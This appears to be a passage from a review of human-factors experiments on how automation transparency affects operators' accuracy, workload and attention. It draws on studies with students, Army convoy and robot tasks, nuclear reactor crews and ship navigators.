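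We would expect this if people have to learn to read the graphs before the graphs save them any work. The Army's route-planning experiments showed a similar pattern, with the extra time for fuller displays shrinking as participants gained experience. Fifty missions of up to 30 seconds each take at most 25 minutes, which is a short learning period by the standards of a real job, but many experiments end even sooner. Mercado and colleagues gave participants only eight missions at each level of transparency. An experiment that short may mostly measure the effort of learning a display.

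Students may also have learned to trust the Recommender and stopped checking its figures. That could explain the faster decisions and the greater acceptance of correct advice, but not why they became better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice.

The practice effect is less certain than it looks from the three large numbers. Each comparison had only about 29 students per group, so a moderate advantage in the first block could have gone undetected. Tatasciore and colleagues did not directly test whether the advantage grew between the first and last blocks, and they attribute the statistical interaction between transparency and block order to everyone's general improvement. Transparency's effect on workload did not depend significantly on block order, so it is unclear whether practice makes the display feel easier as well as faster.

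The participants were still learning when the experiments ended. Nearly all were students, most of them around 20 years old, whose only practice was about 20 missions without the Recommender. The researchers repeatedly warn that experts differ from students in skill and motivation, and that real operators handle more complex information while doing other tasks. Gegoff and colleagues also caution that operators in the field may not get the immediate feedback participants had, which would make it harder to learn when the graphs are wrong.

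## Time pressure, concurrent tasks and letting operators choose the detail

Participants in most of the Western Australian experiments had about 25 to 30 seconds for each mission and no other task, so the experiments may have missed extra workload from the display. Any extra workload should appear when operators are short of time or attention. Experimenters have tested this with shorter deadlines, second tasks and additional agents.

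### Half the time to decide

In their time-pressure experiment, Tatasciore and Loft gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject the Recommender's advice. In the later experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, correct decisions took 14.2 seconds on average, even with no added information. By Wickens's definition, that is a workload of 57 percent under a 25-second limit and 118 percent under a 12-second one. The second figure is probably too high because people can hurry, but many participants with 12 seconds must have had to skip something.

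The shorter time limit made participants less accurate and raised the workload they reported. High transparency made them more accurate, but it did not reduce the harm from time pressure. It also did not increase that harm, as an overloading display would have, so the result is somewhat reassuring about overload.

An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that people at low transparency choose the right vehicle on 80 percent of missions when they have 25 seconds and on 72 percent when they have 12. Their workload rises from 45 to 57. At high transparency with 25 seconds, they are right 86 percent of the time and their workload is also 45. The results at high transparency with 12 seconds could then look like any of these:

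| Effect of the fuller display under pressure | Right decisions | Workload |
|---|---|---|
| It protects people from the pressure | 84% | 50 |
| It neither protects nor overloads them | 78% | 57 |
| It overloads them | 70% | 66 |

In the last row, people do worse with the explanation than without it, and the deadline raises their workload by 21 points instead of 12. The experiment's results fit the middle row best.

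A milder overload would be easy to miss, however. Suppose that high transparency improved accuracy by 6 points at 25 seconds but by only 2 points at 12. The average benefit and the difference between the two benefits would both be 4 points, but the standard error of the difference would be twice as large, because averaging cancels out some of the chance variation that subtracting adds up. An experiment with an 80 percent chance of detecting the average benefit would have only about a 29 percent chance of detecting that the benefit had shrunk.

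Tatasciore and Loft infer that time pressure can affect how people process transparent information. That may be true, but the deadline also hurt people at low transparency, who had little explanation to process. They had to do the calculations unaided, and 12 seconds is a short time for that too.

Operators under time pressure can always save time by agreeing with the automation. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* reports that the accuracy benefit came more from accepting correct advice than from rejecting incorrect advice, as it did in the group's pooled analysis.

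### A second task

The evidence is less favourable when people have other tasks to do. In *Do concurrent task demands impact the benefit of automation transparency?* (Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft, 2023), participants assigned vehicles with the Recommender's advice, both with and without other tasks to do unaided. The extra tasks made them less accurate at using the advice, slowed their decisions and raised their workload ratings.

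The benefit of high transparency also changed with the number of tasks. It made participants more accurate when they had only the vehicles to manage, and faster, more trusting and more likely to agree with the Recommender when they had other tasks as well.

Participants probably coped with the other work by checking the Recommender's advice less, which would explain why they decided faster and why the accuracy benefit disappeared. The benefit could also have disappeared because they no longer had enough capacity to use the explanations, but then they should have taken longer or felt more loaded. A screen full of the Recommender's calculations may have made the advice look sound enough to accept, which left more time for the other work. Tatasciore, Bowden and Loft also interpret the results as greater reliance on the automation.

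Faster decisions are therefore not always a sign that a display saves work. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how carefully people check if the agent is usually right. Suppose an agent gives correct advice on 80 of 100 missions. A careful operator who accepts 90 percent of the correct advice and rejects 60 percent of the incorrect advice makes 84 right decisions. An operator who accepts all the advice without checking it makes 80, only 4 fewer, but follows 20 incorrect recommendations instead of 8.

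The accuracy benefit survived a short deadline but not a second task, possibly because people with 12 seconds could still give the mission their full attention, whereas those with other work had to keep looking away from it. Comparing an explanation with a map, symbol by symbol, is hard with repeated interruptions. The difference between the experiments could also be due to chance, since both rely on comparisons that need large samples.

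Detecting this kind of burden would require more than ratings. In *A Capacity Coefficient Method for Characterizing the Impacts of Automation Transparency*, Fallon, Blaha and colleagues propose a measure of how efficiently people process information. In its usual form, the capacity coefficient compares how fast a person handles two sources of information together with the speed predicted from their performance on each source alone. A value below 1 means that the person handles both together less efficiently than predicted. They demonstrate the method with data from one participant, so they offer a tool more than a finding. Researchers using it would still have to check accuracy, because someone who ignores the explanation will also respond quickly.

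### More agents

Supervising several agents can also leave operators short of attention. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Multi-Agent Quantity, Type and Transparency on Mental Workload*, tested this with two agents. One recommended which uncrewed vehicle to send, in a task adapted from Bhaskara and colleagues (2021). The other kept a ship on a set path while the participant watched four readings and chose one of five responses, from "OK" to a full takeover.

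In the first experiment, 12 students worked with either one agent at a time or two at once. The two agents were either of the same kind or of different kinds. The total number of tasks was always the same. In the second experiment, 22 other students used low- and high-transparency versions of the agents. These are the average NASA-TLX scores:

| | Same kind of agent | Different kinds |
|---|---|---|
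| Experiment 1, one agent at a time | 38.6 | 41.0 |
| Experiment 1, two agents at once | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Experiment 2, low transparency | 40.6 | 43.5 |
| Experiment 2, high transparency | 35.2 | 37.6 |

Watching two agents at once raised workload by 8.5 points, even though the students had no more tasks to complete. High transparency lowered workload by 5.6 points (95 percent confidence interval about 2.9 to 8.4, calculated from the reported test). The reduction was about the same whether or not the agents were of the same kind. With high transparency, the students also gave more correct responses (82 percent instead of 74.5) and reported better situation awareness.

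The 5.6-point fall is about 0.7 standard deviations in these students' ratings, much larger than the 0.16 to 0.20 in the Western Australian experiment on confidence labels. But at high transparency, the ship's system analysed abnormal readings as well as marking them, which helped with the diagnosis that was the student's job. The vehicle agent also showed how it had calculated two of its scores, which students could otherwise work out from formulas they had in both conditions. Some of the fall in workload therefore came from the agents doing work that students would otherwise have done. Students rated each condition as a whole, so the results don't show how much of the fall came from each agent.

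The researchers also did not vary the number of agents and the level of transparency in the same experiment, so it is unclear whether the reduction in workload would hold when an operator watches two agents at once, since the fuller displays would then compete for attention. Xu and colleagues recommend transparency for teams in which people have to work with several agents. Their results suggest that it can help, but not that it would offset the load of an additional agent.

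### Explaining the limits of automation to a team

*The Burden of Communication* (2020) examines people who work with both a teammate and automation. In a simulated navy setting, two-person teams classified contacts, the objects detected around a ship, with or without automated support. The researchers didn't explain the automation's limits to participants in one experiment, but did in a second.

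Teams classified fewer contacts when they had automated support, and fewer still when they knew about its limits. The researchers suggest the extra information may have confused people or changed their priorities.

The explanation was spoken, so it added nothing to the screen that could slow people down. The drop more likely came from how they used what they had learned. A team that knows when its automation fails may double-check more contacts and so finish fewer. Whether that is a loss depends on how many mistakes the checks prevented, which a count of classified contacts doesn't measure. The comparison was also between two experiments, so other differences between them may have contributed to the drop.

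The result concerns output rather than workload. A team that classifies fewer contacts, but more carefully, may feel no busier. Even so, the drop in output caused by the explanation would matter to a navy that needs every contact classified.

### Letting operators choose

If explanations help with some decisions and hinder others, operators could call them up only when they want them. Tatasciore and colleagues tested this in two experiments, reported in *Adaptable Automation Transparency*. They hoped people would read an explanation more thoroughly if they had asked for it, but expected workload to rise because deciding whether to ask takes some mental capacity.

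In Experiment 1, students looked at each mission for 6 seconds, rated its difficulty from 1 to 10, and then picked low or high transparency before the advice appeared. In Experiment 2, students started every mission at low transparency and could switch to high at any time with one click. People in a pilot study had been more reluctant to ask for the fuller display than the researchers expected, so the researchers made it appear without delay and kept it from cluttering the screen.

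Even so, students chose high transparency on fewer than half the missions:

| | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 73 | 88 |
| Missions with high transparency | 39% | 43% |
| Never chose it | 12 | 21 |
| Always chose it | 4 | 12 |
| Sometimes chose it | 57 | 55 |

People varied widely around these averages, with standard deviations of 36 and 40 percentage points. In Experiment 1, students rated missions 5.5 for difficulty when they chose high transparency and 3.9 when they did not, a difference of about one standard deviation. In Experiment 2, 63 percent of those who used the fuller display at least once said they had based the choice on difficulty, for example choosing it when several weather conditions mattered.

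Compared with either fixed display, having the choice did not make students better at telling correct advice from incorrect, and it did not significantly change how quickly they made correct decisions.

An earlier experiment, *Demand-Driven Transparency for Monitoring Intelligent Agents* (Vered, Howe and colleagues, 2020), had more encouraging results. It compared people who requested information as they needed it with people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order. According to Tatasciore and colleagues, those who could choose asked for high transparency on 68 percent of trials. They decided faster, trusted the agent more and were about as accurate. But stepping through every screen takes time in itself, so this comparison doesn't show whether choosing is better than seeing all the information at once.

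The gap between 68 percent and the average of 41 percent in the later experiments is hard to interpret for a similar reason. How often people ask for more information depends on what they already have. In the Western Australian task, the low-transparency display and the map together contain everything an operator needs to find the right vehicle unaided. People whose basic display leaves out something essential would ask more often.

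### Why workload rose in one experiment only

In Experiment 1, students rated their workload higher after missions on which they chose the level than after missions on which the researchers set it, even though they had completed only 50 missions with a choice and 100 without. Based on the reported test, the difference was about 0.29 standard deviations of the individual changes in rating, or about 4 points on the NASA-TLX if those changes have a standard deviation of 15.

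The displays themselves can explain very little of this increase in workload. Students had high transparency on 50 percent of missions when the researchers set the level and on 39 percent when the students chose it. If high transparency lowers workload by 3 points, having it on 39 rather than 50 percent of missions would raise the average by only 0.3 points. The extra button press doesn't explain the increase either, because students also had to confirm the level when the researchers set it. The most likely cause is the effort of deciding 50 times whether an explanation would be worth having.

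In Experiment 2, workload did not differ significantly between low transparency, high transparency and a free choice of level. Tatasciore and colleagues suggest that the two experiments had different results because they measured workload differently. In Experiment 1, students filled in the NASA-TLX once after each block, and one block mixed both fixed displays. In Experiment 2, participants rated their workload from 1 to 10 right after each mission, which the researchers consider more precise.

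The two measures may also have measured different things. A questionnaire at the end of a block covers everything in it, including the repeated choices and any frustration they caused. Someone rating a single mission is more likely to think about the vehicles and the weather. Deciding whether to click might add too little effort to any one mission to raise its rating from 4 to 5.

But the task had changed too. Students in Experiment 1 had to choose before they knew what the Recommender would advise. Those in Experiment 2 could see the advice first, and could avoid choosing by leaving the display as it was. This may have been less work. The lack of an effect in Experiment 2 is also uncertain, because the overall test only just missed significance and the researchers did not then compare the individual conditions. We therefore can't tell from these results whether a well-designed choice adds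 workload.

### Too much effort, or not needed?

Tatasciore and colleagues think students often declined the fuller display because it gave them more to process, and people prefer to spend as little mental effort on a decision as they can. If so, the students' choices show that the fuller display takes effort that workload ratings have not measured. The obvious alternative explanation is that the students did not need the extra information. On a mission where one quantity carries 80 percent of the weight, an operator only has to find out which vehicle is better on that quantity.

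These explanations are compatible. If the fuller display had taken no effort to read, students would have had little reason to decline it even on an easy mission, since it might still have helped. Their choice suggests that the effort outweighed the benefit they expected, but if they expected almost no benefit, even a tiny effort would have been enough.

A small cost on easy missions could still matter, because a saving on hard ones might hide it. Suppose that reading the explanation always takes 5 units of effort. It saves 2 units of calculation on an easy mission and 10 on a hard one, and 60 percent of missions are easy. Compared with low transparency, the change in effort would be:

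| | Easy missions | Hard missions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always high transparency | +3 | −5 | −0.2 |
| High on hard missions only, if choosing takes no effort | 0 | −5 | −2 |
| High on hard missions only, if choosing takes 2 units | +2 | −3 | 0 |

An experimenter comparing the two fixed displays would find almost no difference in workload, even though the explanation added work on most missions. The example also shows how operators could choose sensibly without reducing their workload, because the effort of choosing cancels out the saving. Researchers could test this with ratings like those in Experiment 2, by comparing low and high transparency separately on easy and hard missions.

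Students in Experiment 1 knew that a wrong choice on a high-risk mission would cost them more of their bonus, but they did not choose high transparency significantly more often on these missions (40 percent) than on low-risk ones (37 percent). If they had seen the display as a way to catch mistakes and had declined it only to save effort, they should have asked for it more often when mistakes were expensive. They may instead have seen the graphs as help with difficult sums and relied on the map to check the advice. The stakes could also have been too low to matter, but the same kind of penalty made people check the advice more in the 2021 experiment by Loft and colleagues.

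Tatasciore and colleagues hesitate to say that students opened the display too rarely, because it is unclear whether opening it more often would have helped them. Students tended to open it on harder missions, where people make more mistakes anyway, so comparing their accuracy with and without it would make the explanation look worse than it is.

Declining may have been the right decision for some people. *The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) reports an experiment that used the vehicle-selection task with no, medium or high transparency and measured participants' attention control, the ability to stay focused on relevant information and ignore the rest. Transparency improved accuracy for people with better attention control but did not benefit those with weaker control. The explanations evidently took some capacity to use, even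 for people under no unusual pressure. If people who struggle with a fuller display can tell that it isn't helping them, some of the students who never opened it may have been using limited attention well. An experiment that measured attention control and then let people choose whether to open the display could test this.

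## Eye-tracking studies of attention to transparent displays

Two US Army Research Laboratory programmes tracked people's eyes while they worked with a transparent agent. In one, people only watched a robot, and in the other they accepted or rejected an agent's proposed changes to a convoy's route. Participants in both also had to look out for threats, so any extra attention to the agent could have left less for that task.

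### Watching a robot and looking out for threats

The autonomous squad member is a simulated robot mule that carries supplies for a group of soldiers. It makes its own way to a rally point, and decides when to go round an obstacle or take cover. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen (2017), in *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member*, had 60 people monitor the robot while watching a virtual environment for threats. Each participant used four displays, in varying order:

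| Display | What it added |
|---|---|
| Level 1 | The robot's location, goal and resources, and what it perceived of its surroundings and squad |
| Levels 1 and 2 | An icon for the main motive behind its actions, such as saving time or resources |
| Levels 1 to 3 | The resources it expected to use and the time it expected to need |
| Levels 1 to 3 with uncertainty | Auras around icons whose information was uncertain |

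According to *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, participants understood the robot's reasoning better when the display included its predictions than when it stopped at Level 2. The choice of display accounted for about 6 percent of the variation in comprehension scores, a medium-sized effect by convention. Participants who saw the predictions were also better at projecting the robot's future state, probably in part because their display contained answers that people with a sparser display had to work out.

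Workload ratings did not differ between the displays. Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues had reported the same pattern in a 2016 conference paper, *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member*. Awareness was best when the display included predictions, and NASA-TLX ratings did not change.

Eye tracking did show a difference. The 2017 paper reports more "cognitive processing" at the higher transparency levels. This evidently refers to the longer fixations that van de Merwe and colleagues counted as an increase in workload.

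The longer fixations make it less likely that workload ratings stayed level because people ignored the added information, as they may have done in the 2015 trial with 45 students. The Army overview concludes that participants used the information effectively without significantly higher workload, but it doesn't report how many threats they missed, which is needed to judge whether the extra attention did any harm. The longer fixations show only that people processed the display differently.

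### What a longer fixation or a wider pupil can mean

*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), the full Army report on the convoy experiments, lists mixed findings from earlier research on each eye measure. Longer fixations can accompany deeper processing or a harder search. In studies of people who had to stay alert for long periods, they could also indicate boredom or daydreaming. More fixations can mean a harder search, but some studies found fewer fixations at higher workload. Pupils widen with interest as well as effort.

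A fuller display also gives people more to read, which should mainly raise the number of fixations on it. Someone who reads twice as much text at the usual pace will make about twice as many fixations, each about as long as before. Longer fixations suggest that the material is harder to take in or that people are thinking about it more carefully, and performance can help to distinguish these explanations. People are probably making use of what they see if their decisions improve as fixations lengthen, and probably struggling with it if their decisions get slower and worse.

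Timing is another problem with measuring pupil size. Medical Xpress (2020) describes an Army experiment with easy and hard mathematics problems, in which thinking had both a rapid, brief effect on pupil size and a slower, lasting one. Steven Thurman, the senior author, suggested that in complex real settings pupil size may be most reliable when researchers average it over several seconds or minutes. Such averages would suit a study of fatigue but are less useful for finding out whether one line of explanation read in two seconds was hard to follow.

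### The convoy experiments

Participants in the convoy experiments managed three vehicles: the one they rode in, a drone and a ground robot. When the map showed a hazard on the planned route, an agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour. Each 30-minute mission had six suggestions, and two were wrong, for instance because command had reported that the hazard had cleared. During each mission, participants also answered 18 questions about the situation and clicked on hostile targets in the vehicles' camera feeds.

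At low transparency, RoboLeader gave no reason for its suggestion. At medium transparency, it gave a reason, such as a possible bomb, and at high transparency, it also gave the number of hours since it had received the report. In Experiment 1, participants had information about hazards on their current route only. In Experiment 2, the map showed hazards on both routes, and RoboLeader listed all of them in its explanations and rated how heavily each one counted.

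Each experiment had 60 participants, 20 at each level. They completed three missions, so each of them faced six wrong suggestions and twelve correct ones:

| | Exp. 1 low | Exp. 1 medium | Exp. 1 high | Exp. 2 low | Exp. 2 medium | Exp. 2 high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.50 |
| NASA-TLX | 64.7 | 65.2 | 60.7 | 67.0 | 62.8 | 61.5 |
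| Decision time | 7.6 s | 7.5 s | 8.1 s | 10.9 s | 12.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Average fixation | 261 ms | 277 ms | 267 ms | 279 ms | 264 ms | 272 ms |
| Pupil diameter | 3.74 mm | 3.62 mm | 3.51 mm | 3.77 mm | 3.43 mm | 3.48 mm |
| Targets detected | 44.5 | 45.1 | 44.8 | 45.3 | 47.7 | 40.3 |

In Experiment 1, people accepted about two thirds fewer wrong suggestions when they were given a reason. Adding the age of the report undid most of that gain. Both changes were significant. Individual results varied widely. Eight people accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of them were in the low-transparency group.

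In Experiment 2, the differences between levels were not significant. People accepted few wrong suggestions even without an explanation, apparently because they could see the hazards on both routes. But they also rejected over three of the twelve correct suggestions on average, compared with about one in Experiment 1. They made just over 13 correct decisions out of 18, compared with the 12 they would have made by accepting every suggestion. The extra hazards on the map may have made them more likely to reject a detour, whether or not it was the better route.

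Overall NASA-TLX scores did not differ significantly in either experiment. Decision times did not differ significantly in Experiment 1, where the explanations were a few words long. The explanations in Experiment 2 were longer, and people took significantly more time, over two seconds, to accept a correct suggestion when it came with reasons.

### Ratings and eye measures in the convoy experiments

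Participants' pupils were narrower at medium and high transparency than at low, which is at most weak evidence of less effort. The only significant differences were in Experiment 2, where the low-transparency group had wider pupils than the medium group (p = 0.039) and than the other two groups combined (p = 0.045). Different people worked at each level, and pupil size varied much more in the low-transparency group than in the others, so a few participants with naturally large pupils could have produced both results.

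Pupils did not widen with transparency in the full results of the convoy programme, which had looked like the probable source of the pupil evidence in the 2020 review by Bhaskara, Skinner and Loft. The review either drew on another experiment or interpreted the convoy results differently. Either way, the convoy data do not support the claim that transparency raises workload.

Ratings and eye measures also disagree less than they first seemed to. In their 2016 conference paper on Experiment 1, Wright and colleagues wrote that physiological measures disagreed with the overall NASA-TLX score. In the full report, pupils were smallest and ratings lowest at high transparency. Fixations in Experiment 1 were 16 milliseconds longer at medium transparency than at low, but the difference was not significant, and in Experiment 2 the medium group had the shortest fixations.

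Even the ranking of the groups by number of fixations depended on which participants the researchers included. The medium-transparency group made the fewest fixations in an analysis of 36 participants from Experiment 1, but the most in a later comparison that covered 58 of the 60 participants.

These averages could hardly have detected the effort of reading RoboLeader's explanations anyway, because each covered a whole mission. In Experiment 2, six decisions of 12.5 seconds each took up about 4 percent of a 30-minute mission. If explanations made fixations 20 percent longer during those decisions and had no effect at other times, the mission average would rise by less than 1 percent, or about 2 milliseconds, while participants' averages typically differed from one another by around 40 milliseconds.

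The squad-member experiment was more likely to detect a difference, because the robot's display was always in view and each participant used every version of it. To detect one in the convoy task, the researchers would have needed to analyse the seconds after each message separately. The lack of an effect in the convoy averages is therefore weak evidence that the explanations were easy to read. Mercado and colleagues' finding that objective workload did not rise deserves similar caution if they also averaged over long periods.

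### Complacent or overwhelmed?

Records of where people look can be more informative than gaze averages for the whole screen. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*, divided the convoy display into areas and analysed participants' gaze in each one alongside their decisions. They concluded that participants who got no explanation probably accepted wrong suggestions out of complacency, while those at high transparency more likely did so because the amount or type of information overwhelmed them.

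This would directly support Bhaskara's warning about too much transparency, but other results from Experiment 1 do not fit it well. Participants at high transparency rated their time pressure at 45.8, compared with 61.8 at medium transparency, and their frustration at 34.0, compared with 48.5. They detected as many targets as the other groups and scored better than the medium group on questions about what was around them. People who could not keep up would probably feel more rushed and notice less. The ratings are only suggestive, because neither difference passes the stricter significance threshold the researchers set for testing six scales at once.

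The conference paper also says that the ambiguous information increased effort. In the full report, effort ratings for Experiment 1 were 76.3 at low transparency (no explanation), 71.3 at medium and 72.3 at high. Effort therefore rose by one point from medium to high and remained lower than with no explanation.

The ambiguity of the report's age is a more likely problem. The researchers told participants what the number meant but not how it should affect their decision, which they list as a limitation. Someone who is unsure what to make of the number may defer to the agent without much effort. The full Army report partly supports this explanation, as it describes people at this level as "out of the loop", meaning no longer actively engaged in the decision.

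The evidence for overload is stronger in Experiment 2, where a single message could give the weight and age of several hazards. Participants at high transparency detected 40.3 targets on average, 15 percent fewer than those at medium transparency. The difference just missed significance (p = 0.052), and the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the reported test, runs from almost no difference to a loss of about 15 targets. Spatial ability predicted how many targets people found, and the high-transparency group scored slightly lower on one test of it. The report estimates that this lower score accounts for only about one target of the seven-target difference.

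Those participants gave mental demand an average rating of 72.3, compared with 76.5 at medium transparency and 83.8 at low. If the loss of targets is real, designers who relied on ratings alone would have been falsely reassured. People can keep their workload down by neglecting part of the job, and they will then rate the task as easier. This gap between ratings and behaviour is more serious than any in the convoy eye data, but each group had only 20 people, so a larger experiment is needed to confirm it.

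### When a longer look is a cost

Looking at an agent's display interferes with an operator's other tasks only if one of them needs attention at that moment. The convoy experiments largely removed this conflict. Once a participant acknowledged a suggestion, the simulation paused until they accepted or rejected it, so no targets went by while they studied the explanation. Reading during the pause therefore cannot explain the missed targets in Experiment 2. Participants may have read part of each message before acknowledging it, or kept thinking about it after the convoy moved on, or the difference may be due to chance. A soldier in a moving vehicle has no such pause, so the same messages could interfere more with other tasks in the field.

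It also matters how people divide their looking. A fixation lasts about a quarter of a second, and one glance at a display can contain many of them. Suppose that each threat is visible for 3 seconds, and that an operator detects it if they look at the scene at any point during that time. In this invented example, the operator always spends a fifth of the time on the agent's display:

| Glances at the display | Share of time on the display | Threats missed |
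|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds in every 10 | 20% | 0% |
| 4 seconds in every 20 | 20% | 5% |
| 6 seconds in every 30 | 20% | 10% |

With 6-second glances, the operator misses any threat that appears in the first 3 seconds of a glance, because it has gone before they look up, but with 2-second glances they miss none. The average fixation duration could be the same in all three rows. An explanation that people can read in several short glances may therefore be safer than one that takes one long glance, even if the total reading time is the same.

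*Gaze-informed signatures of trust and collaboration in human-autonomy teams* found that people working with agents on a real-time task looked back at the agent more often when the environment was complex and less often when the agent was more versatile. It treats these returns as a measure of how closely people monitor a teammate. The study did not compare levels of transparency, but given its result, more frequent glances at a transparent agent could reflect careful supervision in a difficult situation rather than a bad display.

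Recent physiological studies of transparency, including an experiment with US Army pilots, record heart activity as well as pupils and gaze. To judge whether attention to an explanation was worthwhile, researchers also need to know what else was in view while the operator was reading. In the squad-member task, they could compare how often people detected threats that appeared while they were looking at the robot's display with how often they detected threats that appeared while they were watching the scene. If fuller displays caused people to miss more threats while looking at the display, that would show a loss of attention to the scene even if the NASA-TLX score stayed the same.

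## Experiments with reactor operators, ship navigators and army pilots

Most of the experiments so far tested students, but researchers have also tested transparency with licensed reactor operators, ship navigators and US Army aviators. Professionals may already know the information in an explanation, and they have habits that a new display can disrupt.

### Showing what a reactor's automatic devices are doing

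A nuclear plant contains many small devices that act without waiting for an operator. Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, describe five kinds. Interlocks block actions that would be dangerous in the plant's current state. Controllers regulate quantities such as temperature and pressure. Limitations keep the plant within its operating values, and protections keep it within its safety values. Programs switch groups of components on or off in a set order. An operator who sees a pump stop may have to work out whether one of these devices stopped it or it has broken down.

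In two experiments, Skraaning and Jamieson made these devices more visible to licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the controls of a whole plant. According to van de Merwe and colleagues, the new displays showed automatic activity next to the relevant component. Dedicated displays let crews follow controllers and programs in detail, and the system announced some of its actions by voice.

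Crews with this information rated their task as less complex. They also responded faster to minor and major upsets, detected more deviations in the plant, such as alarms, and achieved more of their goals. Because they performed better on these measures, the lower ratings are unlikely to mean that the crews were neglecting part of the job.

This is probably because operators no longer had to search for the information. An operator who is already looking at a valve can see what the automation is doing to it without moving to another screen. Spoken messages leave the eyes free, which should reduce interference with a mainly visual job. The content of the messages seems to have mattered too. The crews' ratings of their situation awareness did not change in the first experiment, when the feedback identified the failed equipment, but rose in the second, when it also gave the reason for the failure.

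The awareness ratings are weaker evidence than the response times, because van de Merwe and colleagues suspect that this questionnaire measures people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself. The workload result has a similar weakness, because the crews rated the task's complexity, and a person can find a task simple and still work hard at it. The review gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so we can't tell whether complexity fell enough for a crew to notice over a shift.

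### An agent that ran the whole plant

In their third experiment, Skraaning and Jamieson replaced the small devices with an agent that carried out the plant's start-up procedure. Slides by Jamieson, which Johnsen (2011) reproduced in *Visualisering og grensesnitt*, describe what appears to be the same system. The agent took the reactor from a cold start to 50 percent power. When something went wrong, for example with the supply of seal steam, it paused and held the plant in its current state. The operator had to solve the problem and press "Continue".

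The agent's displays were separate from those for the plant. One used circles to show what the agent had done and planned to do, with details of the current step and any alarms. Another divided the start-up procedure into sectors to show operators how far it had progressed.

These displays did not change the crews' workload, their awareness of the process or how many of their goals they achieved. But crews who had them detected fewer deviations in the plant and checked system information less often, a problem that workload ratings alone would not have revealed.

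The operators' opinions would not have revealed it either. According to Jamieson's slides, they generally liked the design and trusted the automation more. They thought the displays gave a good overview and helped them predict what the agent would do. They complained that they did not know what strategy to follow when the agent paused, and they wanted more control over it.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* concludes that transparency brings the expected benefits for component-level automation, but urges caution about extending the principle to agents. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) goes further, citing the experiment, which it dates to 2009, as a demonstration that transparency can overload operators and distract them from core tasks. The fall in detection is consistent with distraction,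 but the evidence for overload is weaker, because the crews did not report more workload and still achieved as many of their goals.

The same report uses the Boeing 737 MAX to show the danger of hiding automation. The aircraft had a system that pushed its nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing treated the system as fail-safe, left it out of the flight crew manual and gave pilots no way to see that it was active. In two fatal accidents, a faulty sensor triggered the system, and the pilots fought it without being able to understand it. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that all automation should be visible, and they see little reason to explain a car's electronic stability control to the driver while it silently corrects a skid.

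### Did the extra displays draw attention from the plant?

Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest two reasons for the poor result with the plant-wide agent. Operators may not have had enough capacity to monitor the plant and the agent at the same time, and the separate displays may have drawn their attention. Both are plausible, since an operator studying the agent's next step can miss a pressure change on another screen.

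The first two experiments also included separate displays, for controllers and programs, and detection improved. This is evidence that separate displays are not harmful in themselves. A separate screen may do little harm when operators can consult it briefly about one component. A display that follows an agent through a long procedure keeps changing, so operators may keep watching it.

Operators may also have deliberately left the monitoring to the agent. Jamieson and Skraaning report that the automation in the 2009 experiment did basic monitoring for deviations while the plant was running normally. If the displays made operators trust the automation more, as Jamieson's slides indicate, they had less reason to look for deviations themselves. This would explain why they made fewer checks and detected fewer deviations, and why their workload did not rise.

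The agent itself may have caused some of the drop. The review describes a comparison between displays, in which operators without the agent's displays had to infer the state of the plant from process readings. But Jamieson's slides compare performance with the agent to performance without it. If the slides are accurate, the experiment changed both who ran the plant and what was on the screens, so it can't show how much harm the displays did.

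These explanations make different predictions:

| Explanation | Which deviations operators should miss | Where they should be looking |
|---|---|---|
| The displays draw attention | Any that appear while they watch the agent | At the agent's displays |
| They trust the agent to monitor | Mainly those the agent is supposed to catch | Anywhere |
| Automation makes them less involved | More than when they run the plant themselves | Anywhere, even with the displays switched off |

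Jamieson and Skraaning later searched the performance data for unusually poor results that might show that operators had lost touch with the plant. They flagged 17 probable cases, compared with 127 in which the operator seemed to be involved. After experts examined the 17, the researchers concluded that the severe lapses they had expected from so much automation were absent.

That makes a complete loss of contact with the plant unlikely. It is weaker evidence about the smaller drop in detection, because a modest decline that affects most operators will not show up in a search for unusually poor results.

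The 2009 experiment also varied the staffing of multiple reactor units, the overview displays and the complexity of the scenarios. Its operators had never worked with automation that controlled a whole plant, so some of the lost detections may be due to the effort of learning a new way of working. Attention to the displays is still a reasonable explanation, but none of the published results show where the operators were looking.

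### Navigators and a collision-avoidance system

A person may still need to judge whether an autonomous ship's plan for avoiding other traffic is sound. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, Van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues asked 34 navigators to interpret the output of an autonomous system for avoiding collisions and groundings.

The experiment used 16 traffic situations, some simple and some complex. The display had four levels of transparency, which differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

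The navigators had better situation awareness at higher transparency, and their workload did not rise. But when the display also showed the system's reasoning, they took longer to understand what it had decided and what it planned to do. They did not need the reasoning for this, since a person can tell what a ship is about to do without knowing why. The reasoning may have made the planned route harder to pick out, which would be purely a drawback, or the navigators may have used the extra time to check that the plan made sense, which is part of a supervisor's job.

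Complex traffic lowered the navigators' situation awareness, raised their workload and lengthened the time they needed to understand the system, whatever the level of transparency. The workload measure could therefore detect a change in demand in this group. Any increase due to transparency was probably smaller than the increase due to traffic.

More transparency did not make complex traffic feel easier or remove the delay it caused. It did help navigators maintain one part of situation awareness, as they understood the system's reasoning about as well in complex traffic as in simple traffic. That is useful, but it was also the most likely benefit, because the fuller displays contained the reasoning that the navigators had to understand.

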